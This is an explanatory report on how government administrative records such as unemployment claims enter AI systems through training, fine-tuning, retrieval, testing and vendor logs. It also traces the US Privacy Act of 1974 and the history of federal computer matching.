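# Government administrative records as training data for AI: the rules and their gaps

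## Administrative records and how AI systems learn from them

An administrative record is information about a person that a public body collects to run a programme. Examples include tax returns, benefit claims, hospital files, immigration applications and civil servants' personnel files. The American definition, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Providing and Using Administrative Data for Statistical Purposes* (2014), covers data that are held by an agency, its contractors or its grantees and were collected for a reason other than statistics. The US federal government keeps such records in hundreds of databases, according to *A Privacy Act Primer*, a brief from AISP, a data-sharing centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The records cover most of a person's life. *Personal Information at Risk* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, notes that Social Security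 starts collecting data when parents apply for a newborn's number and adds more each time payroll tax is taken from a wage.

Agencies have long used software on these files. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* reports that the agency has used AI for more than 20 years. Language models have expanded what such software can do because they can process free text, such as a claimant's letter, a doctor's notes or a hearing transcript, as well as form fields.

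### Why developers want the records

A population register covers everyone, while most datasets about people cover only those who agreed to take part. Sweden's registers track residence, education, work and income over several decades, and *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned those entries into written life histories from which language models could predict who would move house. Administrative files also record outcomes. An unemployment file, for example, contains the claimant's account, the employer's account and the decision. A developer building a model to predict or draft decisions needs that combination, and would otherwise have to pay people to produce it.

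The benefit of scale is less clear. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained on registers covering about 4 million people, with most of the data reaching back to the mid-1990s. Others trained on a survey with known outcomes for 987 people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's score, but after correction for this it still scored 0.63. Adding training cases beyond roughly 100,000 improved the register model only marginally.

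The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, which no register records. Births also depend partly on chance, so the result does not apply directly to benefit decisions, whose outcome the agency itself determines. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a developer always needs the whole national file.

Much of the text used to train commercial language models comes from public web pages, which somebody chose to publish. People have less choice about the information in administrative records. They can't choose whether to file a tax return, and they risk losing unemployment benefits if they won't explain why a job ended. Data & Society (2025), an American research institute, argues that people answer accurately because they expect their information to be used only for a specific, limited purpose. Its examples include gambling debts that taxpayers disclose to the tax authority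 and family finances on the student aid form. If that is right, careless reuse would eventually make the records less accurate and so less useful to developers.

### Five routes into an AI system

When a warehouse worker quits over unsafe staffing and claims unemployment benefit, the worker explains why the job ended and the employer gives its own version. An official called an adjudicator may send both of them further questions before deciding. If the worker appeals, the file also includes a hearing transcript and evidence. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, appeal papers can contain tax information, social security numbers and details of a claimant's health, family and finances.

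Training an AI model on this file adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The software gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is how the error changes as each parameter changes, and η is a small step size. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an existing model with a smaller, specialised dataset. Inference runs the finished model on an input without changing its parameters.

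The worker's claim can enter by any of five routes.

| Route | Do parameters change? | Who holds a copy of the claim afterwards? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Yes, all of them | The agency, plus any developer that received the data | Whoever controls the model |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, some or all | The agency, plus any developer that received the data | The agency; also the vendor, if it keeps the tuned model |
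| Retrieval at inference | No | The agency, often on a vendor's cloud | The agency through faster work, the vendor through fees |
| Testing | Not directly | Whoever ran the test | The agency as buyer, the vendor as developer |
| Vendor logs | Only if the vendor later trains on them | The vendor, for as long as the contract allows | The vendor and its other customers |

Training from scratch begins with random parameters, so everything the model can do comes from the data. One entry in the Dutch contest was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned from life courses written in a symbolic code. The worker's claim would appear there as one event in a long sequence of jobs, addresses and payments. Foresight, a health model from University College London and King's College London, learns from the records of 57 million people in England to predict the next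 medical event from earlier ones, according to the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training took place inside a secure computing environment and lists the project as paused. A secure environment controls where the raw records go, but who may take the finished model out of it is a separate decision.

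Colorado is the best-documented case of fine-tuning on benefit claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department to build a model that would draft an adjudicator's follow-up questions. The department's files contained more than 3.3 million disputed or undisputed job separations. Each training example paired a claim and a short instruction with questions written by an experienced adjudicator and then tidied by a larger model. The team tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on 46,000 of these examples. In an example based on the warehouse worker's case, the claim would be the input and the adjudicator's questions would be the output to imitate.

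The Colorado team used a technique called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a correction that is added to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. With the setting the team chose, B and A together contain only about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million. What the model learned from the claims can therefore be stored in a small separate file, which anyone with access could copy to another installation of the same base model. The records stayed inside the department's own cloud environment throughout. Because this was required, the researchers chose models they could download over commercial ones that run on a vendor's servers.

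All eight adjudicators in the trial called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers who did not know which drafts had AI help showed no overall preference for the AI-assisted ones.

Nevada's employment agency pays Google to run a tool that uses retrieval to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. Software searches a database of state unemployment law and past appeals and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model writes from that. An agency spokesperson told Gizmodo that the state would train no new model. A worker's file could enter this system twice, first as the appeal awaiting a ruling and later as a past appeal that influences someone else's. Removing it from the database would end the second use. The contract bars Google from using the confidential data for other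 purposes, the spokesperson said, and the state holds the encryption keys, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Gizmodo also reported that the agency's IT administrator referred to a period of fine-tuning, but officials often use that term for any adjustment, so it does not by itself establish that the model's parameters changed.

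Old claims are also used to test AI tools. Nevada ran its tool on past appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The contract requires state workers to judge nine in ten of its rulings correct. Testing does not directly change a model's parameters, but it influences the model if developers make adjustments after each round. The organisers of the Dutch contest limited teams to five submissions in the survey phase because, with enough attempts, a team can fit its model to answers it has never seen.

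*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), is a more ambiguous example. It describes a system that reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help. The developers, mostly staff of the consultancy Accenture, took a ready-made model and tried it on synthetic documents, some public examples and two redacted real letters. DWP describes the system as trained, but the adjustments it details are to label wording and confidence thresholds, which are not part of the model's parameters.

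Vendor logs are the least visible route. If an adjudicator pastes a worker's statement into a hosted chatbot and asks for a summary, the vendor's server runs the model on the text and may store both the statement and the reply. The model doesn't change at that point, but months later the vendor may select stored exchanges to train its next version. The claim then reaches the parameters of a product that many other customers use. Corrections are especially useful for training because each one pairs a model's draft with an expert's improvement. In Colorado, adjudicators left only 22 per cent of the drafts unedited, and Magesh and colleagues suggest that a later system could learn from the accumulated edits. The Colorado edits were made in a system the agency controlled, but edits made in a hosted product could go to the vendor.

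What happens to text that agency staff type into an AI tool depends on the tool's terms of service, whether or not the model was originally trained on the agency's data. The Social Security Administration gave its staff a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model. According to an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW (2025), it had not been trained or fine-tuned on the agency's data, but that describes only the model as delivered. Some agencies try to limit what staff enter. DWP's security policy, for example, forbids staff to upload personal data to an AI tool without explicit approval.

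### One agency or many customers

Two tuned models can be identical as software but differ in who may use them. An agency-only model is used by the body that collected the records and stays under its control. The vendor of a commercial model keeps the parameters and sells their use to others. If Colorado uses its model to help question later claimants in the state, the worker's file is still being used for unemployment insurance, but if a vendor sold the same model to employers who contest claims, the file would be used to help them oppose claimants.

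There are also intermediate arrangements, in which a vendor may host a model that only one agency can use, or build a tool for an agency, hand over everything and keep only what its staff learned about the problem. The contract determines which arrangement an agency gets, and agencies do not always negotiate it well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2026 that agencies buying AI were missing opportunities to apply good practice, including contract terms on data rights. Privacy International, a campaign group, complains in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that outsiders know little about how government models store and process citizens' data, whether a department built or bought them.

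### Purpose, consent and conflicts of interest

Purpose limitation, one of three principles that recur in disputes over these records, is the rule that information collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one without new authority or consent. It can be hard to decide which purposes are incompatible. Experts whom GAO consulted gave the clear case of a business that uses information from tax returns to market products at particular prices. Training a model to question benefit claimants is closer to the original purpose, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is compatible.

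The US Office of Management and Budget urged agencies to share administrative data for statistics, partly to spare the public from answering the same questions again. It limited a statistical purpose to describing groups, and excluded any use that affects the benefits of a particular identifiable person. A model is hard to classify under this definition because its parameters summarise patterns over thousands of claims, much as a statistic does, but the agency then applies them to one person's case.

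Consent means informed agreement that a person is free to refuse. AISP explains that the Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires federal agencies to get written consent before they share identifiable information, with several exceptions. Consent is a weak protection for someone who needs the benefit to pay rent, and agencies often do not ask for it. Nevada does not seek claimants' consent before it puts their appeals through the Google tool, and a columnist in The Nevada Independent objected that claimants cannot opt out. In Britain, according to an internal DWP assessment reported by The Independent, people whose letters the scanner reads "do not need to know about their involvement".

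A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to one party has another interest that could bias their judgement. A contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business, or information it gained through its work, could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over rivals. A firm that processes claims, advises the agency on automation and also sells AI would have such a conflict. Magesh and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in Colorado, where vendors focused their demonstrations almost entirely on speed and paid little attention to whether decisions were right.

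Lawmakers wrote the main American rules for other technology. The 1974 Act covers files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or number, and a 1988 amendment covers computer matching, in which agencies compare sets of records to find people who appear in both. Nobody looks up the warehouse worker by name in a model's parameters, and training need not involve a second set of records. But the parameters may retain pieces of the worker's claim, which engineers call memorisation. A contractor could also train a model entirely inside an agency's secure environment, as the Colorado researchers did, and then leave with the parameters but without any files. The protection of these records now depends on whether rules written for files and matches apply to that model.

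## The Privacy Act of 1974 and the rules it set

The Privacy Act of 1974, still the main American law on what federal agencies may do with people's records, grew out of a dispute about statistics. In April 1965, a committee chaired by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended a National Data Center to preserve the data that federal agencies collected and open them to researchers. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history of the proposal, the committee was responding to a system in which twenty statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and outsiders often could not find out what existed.

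Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the government's Bureau of the Budget, argued in December 1965 that linking records across files was a bigger problem than storing them. Researchers needed linked records to compare, for example, people's schooling with their later earnings. The centre could publish only totals from this work, but its computers would still have to match the entries that concerned the same person. A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the plan in October 1966, partly because it would reduce the number of forms the public had to fill in.

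Congress was already alarmed. Time magazine reported that the proposed centre would draw on data from some 20 agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired House hearings in July 1966, accepted that the planners did not intend to compile dossiers on individuals, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials came under pressure to add more information. He also feared errors, leaks and misuse by staff.

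According to Kraus, the plan's supporters could not explain to the hearings how the centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Dunn later called his brief treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight", and explained that he had been writing for government statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted. The Bureau of the Budget then offered to hold only samples and statistical summaries, but in 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre, and planning had stopped by 1970.

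Agencies still had their own files and could compare them. A 1968 article in *Look* magazine pointed out that this amounted to a data centre, even if nobody built one. A Senate study published in 1974 counted 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, and some agencies had refused to answer its questions.

### The 1973 report

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which ran many such systems, appointed a committee to study them. Its members included computer specialists, state legislators and social service managers, and most of them saw no urgent problem when they first met in 1972. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), proposed a code of "fair information practice" for computerised records in both government and business.

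The code had five principles. No record system may be secret. People must be able to find out what is in their records and how organisations use them. They must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They must be able to correct their records. Any organisation that keeps or uses records must make sure the records are reliable for the intended use and take precautions against misuse.

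The principle on new uses is a strict form of purpose limitation. Under the committee's detailed rules, an organisation could use identifiable data only for the system's stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that person explicitly agreed to other uses. If it widened the purposes, it had to revise its public notice and get the consent of everyone already in the files. A benefits office that wanted to pass old claims to a debt collector would have had to ask each claimant and leave out those who refused.

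The committee concluded that neither the person described in a record nor the organisation holding it should decide alone how to use it, because both have an interest in it. A benefits office, for example, needs to know a claimant's income. The committee allowed exceptions only if a statute created them for a clearly paramount interest of society, and an organisation's own convenience or efficiency did not qualify.

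The committee also rejected a national regulator, because licensing every data system would be costly and complicated and the public might not support it. Enforcement would depend largely on lawsuits. The committee had noticed that people seldom sue when they cannot put a monetary value on the harm, so in addition to compensation for actual loss, it recommended punitive damages and liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance. Courts could also order an organisation to stop violating the rules.

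### Watergate and the bargaining of late 1974

The Act took its principles from the committee and gained much of its political support from scandal. The Watergate affair revealed that the White House had spied on its opponents, and the FBI's COINTELPRO programme had secretly watched and disrupted political groups. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy, 2023), describes the Act as a response to both. Parts of the Act fit that history closely. An agency may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and worship, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. An official who wilfully keeps a system of records without announcing it commits a crime.

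The law ended up covering only government, which had been the subject of the scandals. Senator Sam Ervin's bill, as introduced, also applied to state governments and other organisations and created a Federal Privacy Board, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183*. In committee, senators narrowed its coverage to federal executive agencies. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a plan for reforming the Act from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, notes that the original bill would have covered "private data banks" and so served as a consumer privacy law too. Congress instead asked the Privacy Protection Study Commission to recommend how far, if at all, the Act's principles should apply to private and other organisations, according to the commission's *The Privacy Act of 1974*.

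The House and Senate passed different bills on 21 November 1974, the House by 353 votes to 1. According to *Privacy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, the Senate wanted a powerful board while the House concentrated on people's access to their files. The Senate bill also tightly restricted transfers of personal information, whereas the House bill let an agency share records without consent for "routine uses" it had described in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

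Because the session was about to end, committee staff wrote the final text, although a conference committee of both chambers would normally have settled these differences. The Department of Justice's *Legislative History* says that Congress passed it "in great haste". The Senate gave up its board, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) got the job of writing guidelines. The House kept its routine-use exception, but the compromise limited it to uses compatible with the original purpose. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the final votes to 17 and 18 December. President Gerald Ford signed the Act on 31 December.

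Congress's haste still makes the law harder to interpret. The committee reports explain bills that Congress did not enact, and the main guide to the final text is a short staff analysis of the compromise. Bushkin and Schaen (1975) warned in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* that the two versions of this analysis differ and that readers need both.

### Which records the Act covers

Most of the protections in the U.S. Code's *Privacy Act of 1974* apply only to records in a "system of records." The Act defines a record as any information about an individual that an agency maintains and that includes a name, number or other identifier, such as a fingerprint. A system of records is a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by name or other personal identifier.

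According to ACUS, a federal appeals court held in *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996) that records belong to a system of records only if the agency retrieves them by name or another personal identifier in practice. Being able to search that way is not enough. Disability hearing transcripts that staff look up by the claimant's number therefore belong to a system of records, but the same transcripts may not if staff search them only by hearing date.

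The Act also leaves out many people and public bodies. It defines an individual as a citizen or permanent resident, so it does not protect a foreign student's visa file. It defines an agency as a federal one, so it does not govern state agencies, including the unemployment offices of Colorado and Nevada, apart from a rule on Social Security numbers and the later provisions on matching. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt their record systems from many of the Act's duties, though not from its limits on disclosure.

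### Consent and the need-to-know exception

The Act bars an agency from disclosing a record from a system of records to any person or other agency unless the person it is about has requested the disclosure in writing or given prior written consent. Stuessy counts 12 exceptions to this rule, while APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, counts 13. Many are narrow and cover court orders, the census, congressional committees, federal auditors and emergencies that affect someone's health or safety. A police agency can obtain a record if its head asks in writing, names the portion wanted and identifies the investigation or other enforcement activity. A researcher can receive records for statistical use after promising in writing to use them for nothing else, but only in a form that does not identify anyone.

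The need-to-know exception is much broader. It lets an agency's officers and employees see a record when they need it for their duties. APDU explains that an entire cabinet department counts as one agency, so records can move between bureaus that do very different work. The exception has no compatibility test. An official whose duties change may need a file for a purpose its subject never expected, and the Act does not require a new notice just because a different employee opens it.

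Need-to-know access by an agency's own staff is also hard to trace. For most disclosures, the agency must log the date, purpose and recipient, keep the log for at least five years and show it to the subject of the record on request, but need-to-know access is exempt. A claimant can therefore learn that a disability file went to another department, but has no right under this provision to learn which of the agency's own staff read it.

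### How a published notice replaced consent

Routine use governs disclosure outside the agency. The Act defines it as use of a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected it. The term does not refer to how often the record is used.

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants to send disability findings to state offices that arrange home care. It must first decide that arranging care is compatible with paying disability benefits. It then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* that names the type of recipient and the purpose, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment before it sends the findings. It must also list the routine use on the forms it gives to new claimants. Claimants can object in a comment, but the agency doesn't need their agreement, and the Act's text doesn't require it to contact people who applied before the notice appeared.

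HEW's committee had required both a revised notice and consent for a change like this, but Congress kept only the notice. The comment period was itself a concession. *Privacy Act of 1974*, a digest of House business, records that members amended the bill on the floor to add 30 days of public comment on how agencies interpreted the exception.

There is a good case for some exception of this kind. The government cannot pay a pension without telling the Treasury whom to pay, and asking each pensioner's permission every month would achieve little. APDU calls routine use a "policy escape valve" for cases where consent won't work, and points out that the published wording then limits what the agency can legally do. The negotiators of 1974 hoped the definition would make agencies plan their uses of information in advance. ACUS notes that courts have helped by requiring the notice to identify each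 use clearly and specifically.

The weak point of the routine use exception is the word "compatible", which the Act does not define. The agency that wants to share the records is the first to judge whether a use is compatible. Few claimants read the *Federal Register*, so a bad judgement may stand until somebody finds it and sues. Agencies later relied on the exception to compare whole files by computer. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan concluded in 2026 that consent under the Act had become a "procedural checkbox". Trahan is campaigning to abolish the exception, but the criticism is fair at least for routine uses, because the agency completes the procedure and the person has no choice.

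### What agencies must do with the records they keep

Other duties apply whether or not an agency shares records. An agency may maintain only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose required by statute or executive order, so a president can add a purpose without asking Congress. The Act defines "maintain" to include using and disseminating, so the relevance rule arguably limits how an agency uses and shares information as well as what it collects.

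When information could count against someone in a decision about benefits or rights, the agency must, as far as practicable, get it directly from that person. The form must state the legal authority for the request, whether an answer is compulsory, the consequences of refusing, and the main purposes and routine uses of the information. An applicant for disability benefits can therefore see before signing where the information may go.

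An agency must keep the records it uses to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to them. Before sending a record to anyone other than another agency, it must also make reasonable efforts to check the record for these qualities, unless it is releasing the record under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency does not always have to resolve a factual dispute to meet the accuracy requirement. In *Doe v. United States* (1987), an appeals court allowed an agency to place the person's explanation beside the disputed information instead.

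The agency must publish a system of records notice (SORN) for every system of records. These notices implement the rule against secret systems. Each one describes the people and types of record in the system, the routine uses, the storage and disposal practices, and how individuals can see and challenge their files. The notices describe only categories of people, so someone who wants to know about their own file has to ask the agency. They can also ask for a correction and, if the agency refuses, request a review and then go to court.

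### Contractors and mailing lists

Subsection (m) extends the Act to some companies. When an agency hires a contractor to operate a system of records on its behalf to accomplish an agency function, the agency must apply the Act's requirements to that system. The contractor and its employees also count as agency employees for criminal penalties. The agency bears the main duty and typically passes it on through the contract. In *Shannon v. General Electric* (1993), for example, the company ran a government laboratory under the Energy Department's supervision and had agreed in its contract to comply with the Act. The court saw no dispute that the Act applied to the company.

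The provision applies only if the contractor operates a system of records. A firm that runs an agency's claims database clearly does. It is less clear whether a firm does so when it receives a copy of the claims to write a report or train a model. The legislative history is little help, because the Senate's drafters were thinking mainly of federal grants for state and local criminal record systems. The Act authorises civil suits only against agencies. If a contractor that is not itself an agency misuses a file, the person harmed has to sue the government under the Act or find another law to use against the company.

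Only subsection (n) of the Act mentions selling information. It bars an agency from selling or renting a person's name and address unless a law specifically authorises it. The drafters had mailing lists in mind, and the subsection does not cover incomes, diagnoses, or transfers made without payment. The Act's ordinary limits on disclosure still apply in those cases, but so do the exceptions to those limits.

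### Penalties and damages

An official who wilfully discloses a protected record, knowing that the Act forbids it, commits a misdemeanour and faces a fine of up to $5,000. Anyone who obtains a record under false pretences faces the same maximum fine. Prosecutors have rarely brought such cases. ACUS counts at least two prosecutions for unlawful disclosure. One defendant pleaded guilty in 1976, and a court acquitted another in 1997 because the evidence showed gross negligence at most.

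Individuals can sue, but the remedy depends on the breach. If an agency wrongly refuses access or correction, a court can order it to comply. For a harmful disclosure, or an inaccurate record that leads to an adverse decision, the remedy is money, available only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The government then owes legal costs and the person's "actual damages", with minimum damages of $1,000 for anyone "entitled to recovery". "Entitled to recovery" could mean everyone harmed by a wilful breach, or only those who prove actual damages.

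The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in *Doe v. Chao* (2004). The Labor Department had used the Social Security numbers of coal miners claiming black lung benefits as case numbers and printed them on hearing notices sent to other claimants, employers and lawyers. One miner, suing as Buck Doe, described his distress at the disclosure but showed no financial loss. The justices held, six to three, that a person must prove some actual damages to qualify for the $1,000.

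That left open whether distress could itself count as actual damages, a question answered in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had concealed his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he claimed disability benefits. Investigators found him by comparing the details of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security's files. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the exchange of his records, claiming only emotional harm. A trial judge found that the agencies had broken the Act.

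The Supreme Court ruled against Cooper by five votes to three. The federal government can be sued only where Congress has waived its immunity, and courts interpret such waivers narrowly. The majority found the term "actual damages" ambiguous, so it limited the term to proven financial loss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that distress is the primary, and sometimes the only, injury that an invasion of privacy causes.

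Under the two rulings, a person must prove a financial loss to recover damages for a wilful disclosure. Someone who loses $40 can recover $1,000 and legal costs, but someone whose medical history reaches an employer recovers nothing if they lose no money. An agency could therefore deliberately and unlawfully hand over a million records and owe no damages under the Act if none of the people affected could prove a financial loss.

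## Computer matching and the law of 1988

When Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, it did not foresee how extensively agencies would use computer matching. Most federal records were still on paper, and agencies used computers to store and retrieve records rather than to compare them, according to *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 1977, one department was comparing millions of other agencies' records with welfare rolls, and the Act's consent rule did not stop it.

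To match records, technicians put two files into the same format on magnetic tape, and a program searched them for shared identifiers, usually Social Security numbers. Each match was called a "hit". A hit proved little by itself, because a clerk might have mistyped a number, and some people were legitimately in both files. Staff therefore had to check the hits by hand, which was the most expensive part of the work.

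### Project Match

In 1977 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of HEW, announced a nationwide search for federal employees who were wrongly receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families. Four years earlier, HEW's own advisory committee had proposed that nobody's information be used for a new purpose without their consent.

In *Project Match*, Raymond Jacobson (1977) explained the procedure to the government's personnel directors. He was executive director of the Civil Service Commission, which held payroll data on federal civilian staff. HEW's auditors would compare those data with welfare rolls in 20 localities. For each hit they would print a form showing the person's welfare entry and payroll entry, the latter including salary, birth date and workplace. The employing agency would add several years' earnings, and the local welfare office would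 then decide whether the payments were proper. Jacobson told the directors that nobody should reveal names or take action before that review, because many of the people would turn out to be entitled to the money; a parent in a low-paid job could lawfully draw AFDC.

The first run, in the District of Columbia, produced more than 1,700 hits. A pilot on HEW's 6,000 Washington employees produced 216. According to Time, 77 of those were ineligible for welfare and another 39 were receiving too much, so just over half the hits pointed to a real overpayment. The national match compared 1.8 million civilian employees with recipients in 21 states, and had produced 26,334 hits when the magazine reported on it. Clarke (1994), a history of matching by an Australian specialist in data surveillance, gives a later payroll count of about 3 million people, which is probably higher because HEW had added the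 armed forces.

| Stage of Project Match | Number | Share of raw hits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 33,000 | 100% |
| Hits remaining after screening | 7,100 | 22% |
| Cases investigated internally | 638 | 1.9% |
| Prosecutions | 55 | 0.17% |
| Convictions | about 35 | 0.11% |

All the convictions were for minor offences, nobody went to prison, and the fines totalled less than $10,000. The first people charged were 15 women from the Washington area, all current or former HEW employees, according to Stars and Stripes' *15 indicted as welfare cheaters* (1978). Prosecutors accused them of mail fraud and of obtaining federal funds under false pretences.

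Clarke finds it paradoxical that officials called the project a great success. The number of convictions does understate what a match can achieve, since a welfare office can stop an improper payment without prosecuting anyone, and the pilot suggests there were many such payments. But HEW would have had trouble showing such results, because by March 1978 it had the 7,100 names and more information than its staff could follow up.

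### How HEW got the tapes

Neither the Civil Service Commission nor the Defense Department wanted to release its payroll tapes, and HEW's own lawyers disagreed about whether the match was legal. The dispute was over the Privacy Act's "routine use" exception, which permits announced disclosures compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes the Commission's general counsel, who objected that employee information "was not collected with a view toward detecting welfare abuses". The general counsel also argued that nobody yet had evidence against any particular employee, so no "degree of probability" of a violation justified handing over that person's record.

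The Commission released the tapes anyway. It reasoned that HEW could obtain the same information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the Privacy Act does not block disclosures that FOIA requires. This reasoning sidestepped the general counsel's objections, because a FOIA requester needs neither a compatible purpose nor any suspicion. The reasoning was also doubtful for the Social Security numbers and birth dates on the tapes, since FOIA has an exemption for personal privacy.

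The Defense Department took a more direct route and published a new routine use. HEW could get the states' welfare rolls because the Privacy Act doesn't govern state agencies. Federal employers could return their completed forms under a statute that required them to answer an inspector general, the official who audits an agency's programmes and investigates fraud in them. HEW could find some legal basis for every transfer, even though Congress had never authorised the project as a whole.

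A group of federal personnel officials asked whether the government should at least tell employees about Project Match. The Justice Department said no, calling it "a law enforcement program". Opponents replied that this description was hardly consistent with routine use. The Defense Department had justified releasing its records as compatible with the reason it collected them, and the Justice Department was now justifying secrecy by saying the government was looking for criminals. OMB told a congressman in late 1977 that compatibility was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

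### The guidelines of 1979 and 1982

HEW wanted to expand matching greatly. Califano sought access to private companies' files, and in its *Annual Report* (1979) the HEW Office of Inspector General asked Congress to endorse regular matches of state welfare rolls against military, civilian and state payrolls, unemployment claims, child support files, death records and Social Security benefits. The office also requested tax data on interest and dividends, which it expected would save $45 million a year in one benefit programme. But it also supported federal guidelines that would keep matching within the "letter and spirit" of the Privacy Act.

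There was little evidence on whether the matches already under way were worth their cost. *Fraud and Abuse in Government Benefit Programs* (Lange 1979), a study funded by the Justice Department, found that agencies were spending large sums on computer detection but had done little to evaluate its costs and benefits. Several states had matched welfare rolls for years, but none had checked whether fraud declined.

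OMB's first guidelines took effect in March 1979. They allowed a match only if its financial benefit would significantly outweigh both its cost and any potential harm to individuals. The agency had to document these estimates and the alternatives it had considered, and report to OMB and the leaders of both houses of Congress 60 days before the match began. The agency also had to return or destroy the personal records within six months, unless the match was continuing. The guidelines suggested that agencies use their own staff for matching rather than contractors.

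In practice these rules changed little. Agencies produced quick estimates when OMB asked for them, the public hardly ever commented, and Congress showed little interest. OMB processed the paperwork but never disapproved a match, and the guidelines didn't make clear whether it had the authority to.

The revision of May 1982 removed many of the requirements, including the cost-benefit analysis, the advance notice to Congress and OMB, and the 30-day comment period on matching reports. It also exempted matches within a single agency. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency helped OMB rewrite the guidelines as one of its first matching projects. President Reagan had set up the council to reduce fraud and waste and to give inspectors general a direct link to the White House. In 1983 OMB added a compulsory checklist and a ten-step procedure that it recommended but did not require. The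 U.S. Department of Agriculture, for example, let each of its agencies decide the specific steps of a match.

### Kusserow and Shattuck

In 1984 the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* published opposing articles on matching. Richard Kusserow, inspector general of Health and Human Services (HEW's successor), defended the practice, and John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it.

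Supporters of computer matching could point first to the money lost through error. Federal auditors had estimated that five welfare programmes alone paid out about $867 million in error in 1978–79 because recipients had not properly reported their income and assets. No office could compare millions of names by hand, but GAO's *Computer Matching To Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs* (1982) told Congress that a computer could do it systematically and efficiently. In a match called Project Spectre, Kusserow's department compared the people receiving Social Security payments with Medicare's records of deaths. It had recovered about $7.5 million by 1983, and Kusserow expected the eventual savings to exceed $25 million. Stopping payments to dead people seems to harm no one's legitimate interests.

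Kusserow also responded to the worry about mistakes. He said that officials running a large match would first check a sample of the hits to see whether the process worked, then correct the payments, "proceeding cautiously against any individual where doubt exists". The public also favoured some matching. In a 1979 survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought agencies were justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records.

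Shattuck objected that a match searches everyone in a file, although the government has no reason to suspect most of them. A police investigation ordinarily starts with some sign of a crime, whereas a match looks for signs of wrongdoing among a whole category of people. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts interpret it to rule out fishing expeditions. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that if a match counted as a search, an agency might have to limit the match's breadth or show that no less intrusive method was available. A match could also reverse the presumption of innocence if a person had to explain away a hit.

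Agencies mostly matched the records of welfare recipients and federal employees. A commission of private-sector advisers appointed by Reagan had recommended using matching to check the bills of large government contractors, but agencies rarely used it that way.

Part of the disagreement was over whether comparing files counts as a search. Court rulings gave Shattuck's position little support. In *Jaffess v. Secretary of HEW* (1975), a veteran lost some of his disability benefit after a match revealed his Social Security income, and a federal court held that he had no constitutional right to stop one agency from sharing that information with another. A year later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court ruled that a bank's records about a customer belong to the bank. The same reasoning may apply to records that a government office holds.

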